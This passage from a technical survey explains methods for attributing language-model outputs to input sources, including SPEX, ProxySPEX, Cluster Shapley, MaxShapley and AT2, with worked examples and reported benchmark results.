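In this form, the birthplace answer has a single nonzero term, I({A, B}) = 1. Another example is the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each lowered the rating that a BERT language model gave the review, but the term for the two together was strongly positive. Removing "never" lowered the rating from +0.98 to −0.96.

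In three models with about 20 input features each, a few thousand of the roughly one million possible terms reproduced the output almost exactly. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues also proved that if the nonzero terms are randomly distributed among the possible combinations of n sources, about K·t·log n runs are enough to find K of them, each involving at most t sources. The proof builds on group testing, which began as a way to find infected soldiers by testing pooled blood samples.

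The method failed on real language models because it amplified noise. The Möbius term for a pair is f({A, B}) − f({A}) − f({B}) + f(∅), so an error in any of these four measurements of a nearly empty context carries over in full to the result. Terms for larger combinations add up more measurements, along with their errors. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all ablations, so small errors mostly cancel.

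### How SPEX decodes interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore switched to the Fourier expansion. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and that each of these involves few sources, usually fewer than five. It fixes all its ablations in advance and gives them a structure that makes the large coefficients easy to identify:

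1. SPEX draws b random patterns of sources and combines them in every possible way, which gives 2ᵇ ablations, or 256 for b = 8. Each still removes about half the sources.
2. A Fourier transform of the 256 results gives 256 sums. Each sum adds up the coefficients of a different group of combinations. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. SPEX repeats the 256 ablations with a fixed set of sources flipped, so that a source goes where it had stayed and stays where it had gone. A coefficient changes sign if its combination contains an odd number of flipped sources. After enough different flips, the pattern of sign changes identifies the combination.
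4. SPEX does all this for three separate draws of the random patterns. Once it has identified a coefficient in one draw, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the other two, which may leave another large coefficient on its own.

The third step keeps the number of passes low. Suppose there are eight sources, numbered 0 to 7 in binary, and a sum contains the coefficient of only one source. Three flips are enough to identify that source. The first flips every source whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the last. The three resulting signs give the digits of the source's number. To identify combinations of up to five sources from noisy results, SPEX takes its flips from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications. It needs 40 flips for 100 sources and 55 for 1,000.

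Counting the unflipped round, SPEX takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 passes for 100 sources and 43,008 for 1,000, an increase of only 37%. The passes are independent, so they can all run in parallel. A smaller b requires fewer passes but leaves fewer sums in which to separate the coefficients. With b = 4, SPEX takes 1,968 passes for 100 sources and 2,688 for 1,000.

The number of passes grows roughly as s·d·log n, where s is the number of large interactions and d is the most sources that any of them contains. Besides these passes, SPEX needs about s·d·n steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor, to design the ablations and decode the results, while methods that list every combination need about nᵈ. This is SPEX's main advantage over those methods, but it doesn't make the passes themselves faster.

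Both assumptions can fail. If ten sources contain the same fact, the function has 1,023 coefficients of size 1/1,024 besides the constant, and many of them involve more than five sources. Kang, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the function isn't sparse.

### Results with up to 2,000 sources

Kang, Butler and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 DROP questions. The sources were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two. A small DistilBERT model rated the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions. They measured faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's output that a surrogate explains on new random ablations, so 1 is perfect.

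All methods in the same row of the table had the same budget. The linear column shows results for a linear regression. The pairs column shows results for a regression that also includes a term for every pair of sources, where fitting it was practical.

| Sources | Passes, up to | Linear | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 21,504 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 27,648 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
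| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 31,488 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 39,168 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 43,008 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| Reviews, 512–1,013 words | 43,008 | 0.61 | – | 0.73 |

For inputs of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX scored 0.71 and linear regression scored 0.59. The linear fits already used so many passes that a larger budget would have improved them little, so most of the gap must be due to interactions.

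On HotpotQA, a regression on all pairs of sentences did about as well as SPEX for inputs of 16 to 63 sentences. For 8 to 15 sentences, it scored 0.63 to SPEX's 0.87, but adding combinations of up to four sentences raised the regression's score to 0.84. Even 127 sentences form only 8,001 pairs, which an ordinary regression can handle. Kang, Butler and colleagues suggest that a refined version of SPEX should fit a LASSO to all small combinations when there aren't too many. SPEX's decoding becomes necessary with hundreds of sources, or when larger combinations matter.

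For the longest HotpotQA inputs, SPEX's surrogate used 73 terms on average and still left 37% of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may come from many small interactions, which a sparse method will miss.

The researchers also checked SPEX against the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators marked as necessary. In one 128-sentence example, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three marked sentences. Across the dataset, its top ten interactions agreed with the annotations better than those of other interaction methods at every budget. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotations don't show which sentences work together. Indeed, the scoring formula gives a single marked sentence the same full score as a correct pair, so it tests whether SPEX found relevant sentences rather than real interactions.

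A case study provides better evidence. GPT-4o mini answered a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. It was wrong 92% of the time. Shapley-style scores attributed the failure to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction between both of these and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is a single example, but it tested the interaction with a new change to the prompt rather than the random ablations SPEX was fitted to.

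### ProxySPEX: fitting trees first

Tens of thousands of passes are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction usually contains smaller ones that are also large. They tested this assumption on 20 examples each of review rating and image captioning. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one source at a time from its combination and checked whether the smaller combination's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, more than 80% were.

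The architect example has this structure too, since the coefficients for A, for B and for the pair all have size 1/4. The same holds whenever an answer needs all of several sources, or any one of several copies, which makes a strong hierarchy less surprising. It does not hold when an answer appears only if exactly one of two sources is present, because then neither source has any effect on average and only the pair term remains.

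ProxySPEX runs the model on random half-ablations, as ContextCite does, and fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the results. A decision tree splits the ablations by whether a particular source is present, then splits each branch by whether another source is present. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier trees. The hierarchy helps because a tree chooses one split at a time, so it finds a pair most easily when at least one member has an effect by itself.

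The Fourier coefficients of each tree can then be computed from the bottom up. At a split on source i, let L be the coefficient of a combination of sources on the branch without i, and R the coefficient of the same combination on the branch with i. In the combined tree, that combination has coefficient (L + R)/2, and the combination with i added has coefficient (L − R)/2.

For example, a tree might split on A and then, if A is present, on B. The split on B leads to 0 if B is absent and 1 if it is present, which gives a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for B. The branch without A is always 0. Combining the two branches gives 1/4 for the constant, −1/4 for A, −1/4 for B and +1/4 for the pair, which is the expansion above. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. On reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy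 of the full set.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues set the budget at α·n·log₂ n passes and tried α = 2, 4, 6 and 8. They used 20 film reviews and 50 DROP questions with 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. They used DistilBERT to rate the reviews and the image model CLIP for the captioned images. For the questions, the main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX tests.

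Averaged over the datasets, ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO at equal budgets. Its lead grew with the budget because LASSO soon stopped improving. At α = 8, removing the sources that ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those that LASSO chose. SPEX did worse. It was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets, and removing the sources it chose changed the output more than removing LASSO's only on the reviews. Kang, Butler and colleagues had found in their own tests that SPEX often beat linear methods even with b = 4, or about 2,000 passes for 100 sources. The two papers used different examples and different linear baselines, so SPEX's advantage over linear methods at a few thousand passes is doubtful.

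Fitting ProxySPEX's trees takes longer than SPEX's decoding, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in model passes. For the same faithfulness, ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX on DistilBERT and five times faster on CLIP, a larger model. The speedup should be greater for models whose passes take longer.

### Later work on trees and sparsity

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which keeps the trees but replaces the Fourier step. That step's running time can grow exponentially with tree depth, so ProxySPEX has to limit either the depth or the number of coefficients it keeps. ProxySHAP computes interaction scores directly from the leaves, which is orders of magnitude faster. On 54 datasets, it had a lower error than ProxySPEX for the same number of model runs.

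ProxySHAP can also correct for what the trees missed. It subtracts the trees' prediction from the model's real output in each ablation, and estimates the interactions in what remains. The correction is noisy, with a variance that can grow as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of passes, where k is now the size of the largest interaction of interest. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 sources, or for budgets far above nᵏ⁻¹. For triples among 100 sources, such a budget would be far more than 10,000 passes. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 sources, the correction didn't improve the explanations and made the computation take about ten times as long.

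Most of the 54 datasets were tables of numbers rather than text. For models with more than 25 features, exact interactions were available for comparison only in special cases, such as when the models were themselves trees. The tests with more than 1,000 features are therefore weak evidence about language models that read long documents.

Two other papers support the sparsity assumption. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes outputs as sums of "and" terms, which apply only when all their members are present, and "or" terms, which apply when any member is present. An input usually had 50 to 150 such terms. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that interactions were highly sparse, though finding them exactly can take exponentially many runs. These counts don't apply directly to SPEX, because a single "and" of five sources expands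 into 32 Fourier coefficients.

### When interactions are worth the passes

The table shows how much larger these budgets are than those of the earlier methods. The token counts assume 30 tokens per sentence and deletion of half the text. SPEX and ProxySPEX replace the deleted text with a placeholder token, which makes each pass somewhat longer.

| | Passes, 100 sources | Passes, 1,000 sources | Tokens, 100 sources | Tokens, 1,000 sources |
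|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64 | 96 | 96,000 | 1.44 million |
| Exact LOO | 100 | 1,000 | 297,000 | 30 million |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 1,329 | 19,932 | 2.0 million | 299 million |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 5,315 | 79,726 | 8.0 million | 1.2 billion |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 43,008 | 47 million | 645 million |

ProxySPEX beat LASSO at 2n·log₂ n passes, the smallest budget Butler, Agarwal and colleagues tested (α = 2). For 100 sources, modelling interactions is therefore worthwhile from about 1,300 passes, roughly 20 times ContextCite's usual budget, though the true threshold may be lower. For 1,000 sources, the same formula gives about 20,000 passes, but this threshold is less certain because the formula assumes that the number of important interactions grows in proportion to n. If that number stays fixed, as it might for a question with a short answer, far fewer passes could be enough.

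Interactions matter less when one sentence contains the whole answer. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues found that modeling interactions had little benefit over linear scores in a multiple-choice task of this kind. Linear scores can also be enough to find the right sources when the sources interact, as in Liu, Wang and colleagues' tests on redundant documents.

A similar result comes from searching for important attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a sparse linear method with 300 evaluations found the heads needed for arithmetic about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget in that test, but it also searched only 96 heads, while the linear method searched 1,024.

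A linear method could therefore select the sources, and a second step could work out how they combine. For example, a user could run ContextCite with 64 passes, keep the ten highest-scoring sentences, and compute every interaction among them exactly by running the model on all 1,024 subsets of the ten, with the other sentences always present. This takes 1,088 passes in total, fewer than ProxySPEX's smallest budget for 100 sources. It would miss interactions with sentences outside the ten, and if one of those sentences repeated the information in a selected sentence, it could hide the selected sentence's effect.

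## Sharing credit among retrieved documents (Cluster Shapley and MaxShapley)

A search engine that writes answers from retrieved web pages may want to share its revenue with the owners of those pages. Attribution scores would then set the payments, so they have to add up to a fixed sum. LOO scores don't, and two owners whose pages contain the same fact would both receive nothing. Research on dividing such payments therefore mostly uses Shapley values, and Cluster Shapley and MaxShapley are two ways to reduce the computation they require.

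The demand for such payments comes from lost traffic. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites an estimate by the marketing agency Seer Interactive that people click on ordinary search results 62% less often when Google shows an AI-written overview. Some companies already pay their sources. ProRata, for example, gives them half its revenue, but it has not published how it divides the money.

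### What the axioms demand

Four conditions, called axioms, single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the full set of documents.
- Symmetry: two documents that add the same amount to every set of other documents get the same credit.
- Null player: a document that adds nothing to any set gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two values are added together, such as those of two queries, each document's credits add up too. A platform can therefore work out credits query by query and total them at the end of the month.

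Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. LOO and Banzhaf values violate efficiency, and splitting the money equally violates the null player condition.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write that retrieved documents generally violate these axioms because their effects aren't additive. This seems to misread the additivity axiom, which concerns the sum of two separate values and holds however strongly the documents interact. A more serious limitation is that the axioms only govern how to divide a value, so they can't make the division fair if the value is a poor measure of what the documents contributed.

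They also don't stop owners from posting copies. If two owners each have a page with the same fact, each gets half the credit. If one of them posts a second copy, that owner has two of the three equal pages and gets two-thirds. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) argue in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that Shapley values discourage redundancy because each copy gets less credit, but the owner who posts the extra copy still gets more credit in total.

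### The cost of regenerating and judging answers

The methods in earlier sections mostly measure how probable the original response remains. This can be the wrong quantity for setting payments. Suppose two pages give the same fact in different words, and the model borrows the wording of one. Removing that page makes the original wording less probable, though the model could write an equally good answer from the other. Nematov and colleagues saw this pattern with near-duplicate documents about invented places. The duplicate that came first in the prompt got the higher score, and swapping the two reversed the scores. In their printed example, the answer also took its wording from whichever duplicate came first.

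The alternative is to measure how good an answer the model can write from each subset of documents. This requires generating an answer from each subset and judging it at least once. Ye and Yoganarasimhan did this for questions about Amazon products. For each question, their system retrieved eight customer reviews, and GPT-4o wrote a summary from each of the 255 non-empty subsets. GPT-4o then rated each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how much relevant information it covered. This took 1,275 calls and cost about $1.30 per question, so answering a question would have to bring in more than that to leave any revenue to share.

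They also calculate the cost for the search company Perplexity, which was handling 400 million queries a month. It would be $520 million a month with GPT-4o and $8.3 million with a small open-weight model. Even the lower figure was about equal to the company's monthly revenue in March 2025.

Generating new answers also adds noise that scoring passes don't have. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan repeated the process, 53% of the variance came from writing the summary and 47% from rating it. Averaging four ratings reduces only the variance from rating. A judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong. Patel and colleagues found that two answers that meant the same to human readers received average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 over ten runs. Identical inputs got nearly identical scores, so rating the same answer more times would not have helped.

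### Sampling orders and sampling subsets

The oldest approximation is permutation sampling, which TracLLM also uses. It adds the documents in N random orders and averages how much each one raises the value. If a single contribution can vary over a range V, then with probability 1 − η every one of the n credits has an error of at most

$$V\sqrt{\frac{\log(2n/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

Like the bound for ContextCite, this one shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is very loose for small sets. For eight reviews rated from 0 to 10, guaranteeing an error below 0.2 with 95% confidence would require sampling about 7,200 orders, even though the reviews have only 255 non-empty subsets.

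The typical error is smaller, but reducing it can still take too many runs for sampling to be worthwhile. Suppose three pages contain the same fact, and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. A page gets credit only when it comes first of the three, which happens in a third of all orders. The standard error of its credit over N sampled orders is therefore 0.47/√N, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 90 orders. With ten documents, each order needs nine new runs, because the empty and full sets are the same in every order. The total is about 800 runs, or fewer if repeated subsets are reused, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values.

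Truncated sampling stops partway through an order once the value is close to its maximum, and gives the remaining documents a contribution of 0. This saves many runs when a few documents contain everything needed for the answer. But it gives slightly too little credit to documents that come late in an order, and sampling more orders doesn't remove this bias.

Kernel SHAP, the weighted regression described with ContextCite, samples subsets of documents instead of orderings. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* refines it without further model calls by fitting the regression 200 times to different portions of the same runs and averaging the results. This brought the estimates for five documents significantly closer to the exact values.

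### Ten runs per document

The same paper proposes a rule of thumb for the number of runs:

$$\min(2^n,\ 10n).$$

For up to five documents, this means running every subset. For six it saves only four of the 64 runs, but for ten it takes 100 runs instead of 1,024, and for 100 it takes 1,000. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* warns that the approximation gets substantially worse with few runs. In the five-passage test in which Kernel SHAP beat ContextCite, its score rose from 0.65 with 10 runs to 0.69 with 15, 0.71 with 20 and 0.72 with 25, which equalled the score of the exact Shapley values. The test shows a loss at two or three runs per document, but it can't show that ten is the right number for longer lists, because with five passages the rule gives the exact calculation.

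Nematov and colleagues provide a better test of the rule, although that wasn't their aim. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions with ten documents each, five of them relevant, and computed exact Shapley values for the log-probability of the original response. For each group size from two to five, they also tried every group of documents to find the one whose removal lowered the log-probability most. The table shows what share of that group each method found, averaged over the four sizes and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 0.35.

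| Method | 32 runs | 64 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Truncated sampling | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Exact Shapley values scored 0.76 with 1,024 runs, and LOO scored 0.57 with 11. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite scored nearly as high as the exact values with 64 runs, or about six per document. The rule of ten looks safe for sets of this size, and perhaps generous. However, all these runs were scoring passes. If each run generated a new answer, the added noise would probably raise the number of runs needed.

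LOO's low score is unsurprising because half the documents could contribute to the answer. Nematov and colleagues report that most methods agreed with the exact Shapley values on the single most important document, usually more than 80% of the time. LOO fell behind when the task was to find several important documents, which is also necessary for dividing money among them.

Nematov and colleagues also tested the methods on questions that need two documents, such as one that names a planet's most popular actor and one that gives the actor's salary. All the methods gave much more credit to the document with the salary. The researchers count this as a failure to capture the first document's role. But the second document contained the actor's name and almost all of the answer's wording, so it alone could make that answer probable. The unequal credit may therefore be an accurate Shapley value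 of the log-probability, in which case a better approximation would not change it.

### Cluster Shapley: similar documents as one player

Sampling methods treat documents as unrelated players and ignore what they contain. Cluster Shapley uses the text to reduce the number of players. For each query, it

1. computes an embedding of what each document says about the query,
2. groups documents so that no two in a group are further apart than a chosen distance ε,
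3. computes exact Shapley values with each group as a single player, and
4. divides each group's credit equally among its members.

In an example about the quality of a game controller, two of the eight reviews said little except that the product was great and cheaper than in a shop. Their exact credits were 0.59 and 0.53. With ε = 0.05, the method put them in one group and gave each 0.58. It formed six groups in all, which reduced the number of subsets from 255 to 63. Its average error was 0.04.

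Grouping introduces an error that more runs don't reduce. Suppose the method groups two of the three pages with the same fact but misses the third because its wording is different. The group and the third page then count as two equal players and get half the credit each, so the three pages get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. A platform might sometimes prefer this error, for example when the grouped pages are copies from one owner, who then gets half the money instead of two-thirds.

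Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested Cluster Shapley on 24 products with two questions each. They fixed one summary and one average rating per subset to keep noise from affecting the comparison between methods. The average credit was 1.08 points. With few subsets, Cluster Shapley had a mean error of about 0.2, compared with more than 0.4 for permutation sampling, truncated sampling and Kernel SHAP. Truncated sampling came second overall. Beyond about 150 subsets, the methods were equally accurate because most groups contained only one review.

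They also tested two rules that need almost no computation. One gives every review equal credit, and the other credits each review in proportion to the similarity between its embedding and the question's.

| Rule | Mean error, points | Mean error, per cent | Share of exact cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 158% | almost 0 |
| Shares weighted by relevance | 0.34 | 32% | almost 0 |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.70 | 0.23 | 26% | 2% |
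| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.50 | 0.19 | 21% | 18% |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.20 | 0.09 | 12% | 60% |
| Cluster Shapley, ε = 0.10 | 0.05 | 9% | 73% |

Measured in points, equal shares and relevance weighting are about equally inaccurate. Equal shares look far worse in percentages because percentage errors become very large for reviews that deserve almost no credit. In the controller example, the credits add up to 9, so an equal share is 1.13. The least useful review, which mostly praised the quick shipping, had an exact credit of 0.17, so an equal share would give it more than six times the credit it deserved.

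With few subsets, the three general samplers also had larger errors in points than equal shares, which require no sampling. A platform that can make only a handful of runs per query should therefore use the documents' text, as Cluster Shapley does, or skip Shapley values. At ε = 0.70, Cluster Shapley needed about five subsets per question, which would cost around three cents.

Product reviews suit this method because they are short and repeat one another. Longer documents that overlap on one point and differ on another would be harder to group. For larger sets, Ye and Yoganarasimhan combine grouping with permutation sampling. Their test with 30 documents used made-up Shapley values and a simulated judge, so it is weak evidence about real answers.

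### MaxShapley: scoring support once

MaxShapley avoids regenerating answers altogether. It takes the answer the user saw, has a language model break it into key points, and asks the model how well each document supports each point, on a scale from 0 to 1. If v_ij is the support of document i for point j, and w_j is the point's weight, the value of a set of documents S is

$$U(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} v_{ij}.$$

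Each key point's score comes from its best supporting document in the set. Because Shapley values are additive, the method can compute each document's credit for each key point separately, then add up the credits.

Suppose three documents support a key point with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The first two both provide support up to 0.6, so they split that part and get 0.3 each. Only the first provides the part from 0.6 to 0.9, so it gets another 0.3. The credits are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the best score of 0.9. Averaging what each document adds over all possible orders gives the same result. If the first document comes before the second, it adds 0.9 and the second adds nothing. If it comes after, the second adds 0.6 and the first adds 0.3. LOO would give credits of 0.3, 0 and 0, leaving two-thirds of the value unassigned.

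In general, sort the n scores from lowest to highest as v₁ to vₙ, with v₀ = 0. The document in position r then gets

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}}{n-\ell+1}.$$

This takes one sort and one pass through the list, with no sampling error. Only the support scores require model calls. With p key points there are n·p scores, and the model can give all the scores for one document in a single call.

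The saving therefore grows with the number of documents. Under the rule of ten runs per document, Kernel SHAP makes 10n runs for n documents. Each run includes half the documents on average, which gives 5n² document readings in total. MaxShapley makes n·p readings for p key points, even if it scores every pair of document and key point in a separate call. With five key points, that is 50 readings instead of 500 for ten documents, and 500 instead of 50,000 for 100 documents.

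### How well MaxShapley agrees with brute force and with people

Patel and colleagues used 295 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and MS MARCO (a collection of search queries), with six documents per question. Two people had labelled which documents were relevant. For the brute-force comparison, the researchers generated and judged a new answer for every subset of the documents. They also gave this comparison's judge the correct answer where the dataset had one.

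MaxShapley used less than 6% of the tokens that brute force did. Kendall's τ between the two methods' document rankings was above 0.5, so, ignoring ties, they put at least three-quarters of all pairs in the same order. The researchers also compared MaxShapley's top-ranked documents with the ones people had labelled relevant, taking the same number of each. The Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both groups divided by the number in either, was above 0.85. For a question with two relevant documents, finding only one of them gives an index of 1/3, so the method must have found every relevant document for most questions.

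Agreement was weaker on MS MARCO, with only a moderate rank correlation. Kernel SHAP, the best of the general samplers in these tests, needed four to nine times as many tokens as MaxShapley to match its rank correlation, and 15 times as many to match its Jaccard index on MuSiQue. LOO did worse than MaxShapley on every dataset.

On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley agreed with the human labels better than brute force did. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the unstable judging of whole answers, which MaxShapley avoids by splitting the judging into smaller questions. Document order still affected MaxShapley, and putting the relevant documents first raised the Jaccard index by 0.12 on 30 MuSiQue questions, so the researchers shuffled the documents before every call.

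Neither measure reflects the size of the credits. A method could rank all six documents correctly and still give the best one twice the credit it deserves. Ye and Yoganarasimhan's errors in points are more informative for payments, but nobody has yet used that measure to compare both methods on the same data.

### Judged support is not influence

MaxShapley never removes a document, so its scores are corroborative, meaning that they measure how much each document supports the answer rather than how much it influenced the answer. The difference matters most when the fact was already in the model's training. Brute force subtracts the quality of the answer the model writes without any documents, so a document that repeats such a fact should get little credit. MaxShapley gives that document full credit because it sets the value of an empty set of documents to 0. A document that the model misinterpreted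 gets almost no credit, as it would from any corroborative method.

This may be acceptable for payments. An owner whose page supports an answer has a reasonable claim even if the model could have answered without it, and a third party can check the support scores without access to the model that wrote the answer. Deletion is better for finding the source of a false or manipulated answer.

Taking the maximum also means that, within a key point, two documents together can never be worth more than the sum of their separate values. If one page names a bridge's architect and another gives the architect's birthplace, neither fully supports the statement that the bridge's architect was born in that town. MaxShapley can credit both pages properly only if the model splits the statement into two key points. The good results on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions usually combine two facts, suggest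 that the model often makes this split.

A second source also adds no value once one document fully supports a point, though readers may trust a claim more when two independent sources confirm it. Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which each additional source adds a fraction λ of the first one's value. With λ = 0.5, the credits in the example rise from 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.45. They did not test the variant, and they warn that it would also reward copies, so a platform would have to detect duplicates first.

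## Learning to read influence from attention (AT2)

ContextCite, CAMAB and AttriBoT need new ablation runs for every response. AT2 (Attribution with Attention) runs its ablations once, on a training set, and uses them to learn how a model's attention weights relate to influence. It can then score the sources for a new response with less computation than one more pass through the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduced the method in 2025, and two of its three creators had also worked on ContextCite.

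### Raw attention and gradients

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. When the model produces a token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far and combines information from them in those proportions. The simplest attention score adds up the weights on a source's tokens and averages the sum over all 1,024 heads and all tokens of the response. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, this score did well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

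Averaging attention across heads is a problem because different heads attend to different parts of the text. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Phi-3.5-mini read a report on an American football game and listed the distances of one kicker's three field goals. One head in layer 19 gave high weight to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 gave high weight to unrelated text. *RCStat* (2025) shows a similar pattern within a single layer, where the best head focused on the relevant text, the worst head attended mostly to irrelevant text, and the average was diluted.

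A few such heads can change a ranking. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.50 on the sentence with the bridge's opening year and 0.05 on the article's first line. Another puts 0.70 on the first line, whatever the question, and 0.05 on the sentence with the year. Averaging the two heads ranks the first line (0.375) above the sentence that contains the answer (0.275).

The other common score that takes little compute uses gradients. It takes the derivative of the response's log-probability with respect to each number in the vector that represents a token inside the model (its embedding), then adds up the absolute values over a source's tokens. This takes one backward pass, however many sources there are. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token, whereas deleting the token is a large change. The gradient also gives little weight to response tokens that the model assigns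 high probability. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw score for that token is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. In a long response, the gradient can therefore reflect uncertain choices of wording more than a date the model copied with high probability.

### One learned weight per head

AT2 keeps the attention weights as they are and learns how much to trust each head. For source i, let a be the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to all of the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. With L layers of H heads, the score is

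$$\mathrm{score}_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i).$$

If all the coefficients θ are equal, this is average attention. AT2 starts from there and adjusts them as follows:

1. Take 2,000 training examples, each with a context, a question and the model's response.
2. For each example, run 32 random half-ablations and record the logit g(v) of the response's probability, as ContextCite does.
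3. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that stay.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured logits.

In symbols, with N training examples and the correlation taken over each example's ablations v₁, v₂, …, training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} \mathrm{corr}_j\Big(g_e(v_j),\ \sum_{i\ \text{kept in}\ v_j} \mathrm{score}_{e,i}\Big).$$

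In the bridge example, ablations would show that removing the first line changes nothing. Training would push the second head's coefficient towards zero, and the sentence with the year would score higher, 0.50 to 0.05.

AT2 needs no sparsity assumption because it estimates 1,024 coefficients from 64,000 ablations of many texts, while ContextCite estimates 100 weights from 64 ablations of one article. The number of coefficients depends on the model, not the number of sources, so a new text with 1,000 sentences needs no more passes than one with 100.

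Because AT2 learns from random half-ablations, it is trained toward roughly the same target as ContextCite, the Banzhaf value of the logit. But its training objective is a correlation, which stays the same if all the scores double. AT2's scores therefore only rank the sources and, unlike ContextCite's, don't show how much a source changes the odds of the response.

AT2 and random ablations also differ when two sources repeat the same information. AT2 reads attention from a single run with every source present. If the useful heads give most of their weight to the introduction and little to the picture caption, AT2 will credit the introduction, even though either sentence would have been enough. Random ablations would credit the two equally. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* acknowledges that attention weights leave out interactions between parts of the input. It also notes that attention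 contributes to the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one generated. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" has 0.4, the heads probably attend to text relevant to both, though only one appears in the answer.

### Tests on documents and on a model's own reasoning

The AT2 paper evaluates the method on responses from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples each from CNN/DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. It compares AT2 with average attention, gradients and ContextCite's regression at 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations, measuring the top-5 log-probability drop and LDS. AT2 beat average attention and gradients throughout. It performed about as well as the regression with a substantial number of ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. The paper reports that ablation methods need at least 32 passes to reach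 similar accuracy.

The coefficients carried over well to new kinds of text. AT2 did about as well after training on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, as after training on examples from the task itself. Its training always used single tokens as sources, but it also worked with sentences.

AT2 can also estimate which parts of a model's written reasoning influenced its final answer. The evaluation used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, on reading-comprehension questions from DROP and opinion questions about global issues. After training on exam problems in law, logic and mathematics, AT2 again performed comparably to regression on ablations.

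High scores on such reasoning can be uninformative, though. In one example, the model answered that religious freedom fosters "social harmony, economic diversity, and political stability". The regression with 256 ablations gave high scores to passages of the reasoning that already listed the same benefits. The answer did come from those passages, but a reader would probably like to know what led the model to list those benefits there.

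The researchers also used the scores to shorten the context for 4,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only the highest-scoring passages and having the model answer again. The answers improved more with AT2 than with the regression at 32 ablations, though both helped. AT2 had been trained on HotpotQA in this case, so the result doesn't show that its advantage would hold on data it wasn't trained on.

### When training pays for itself

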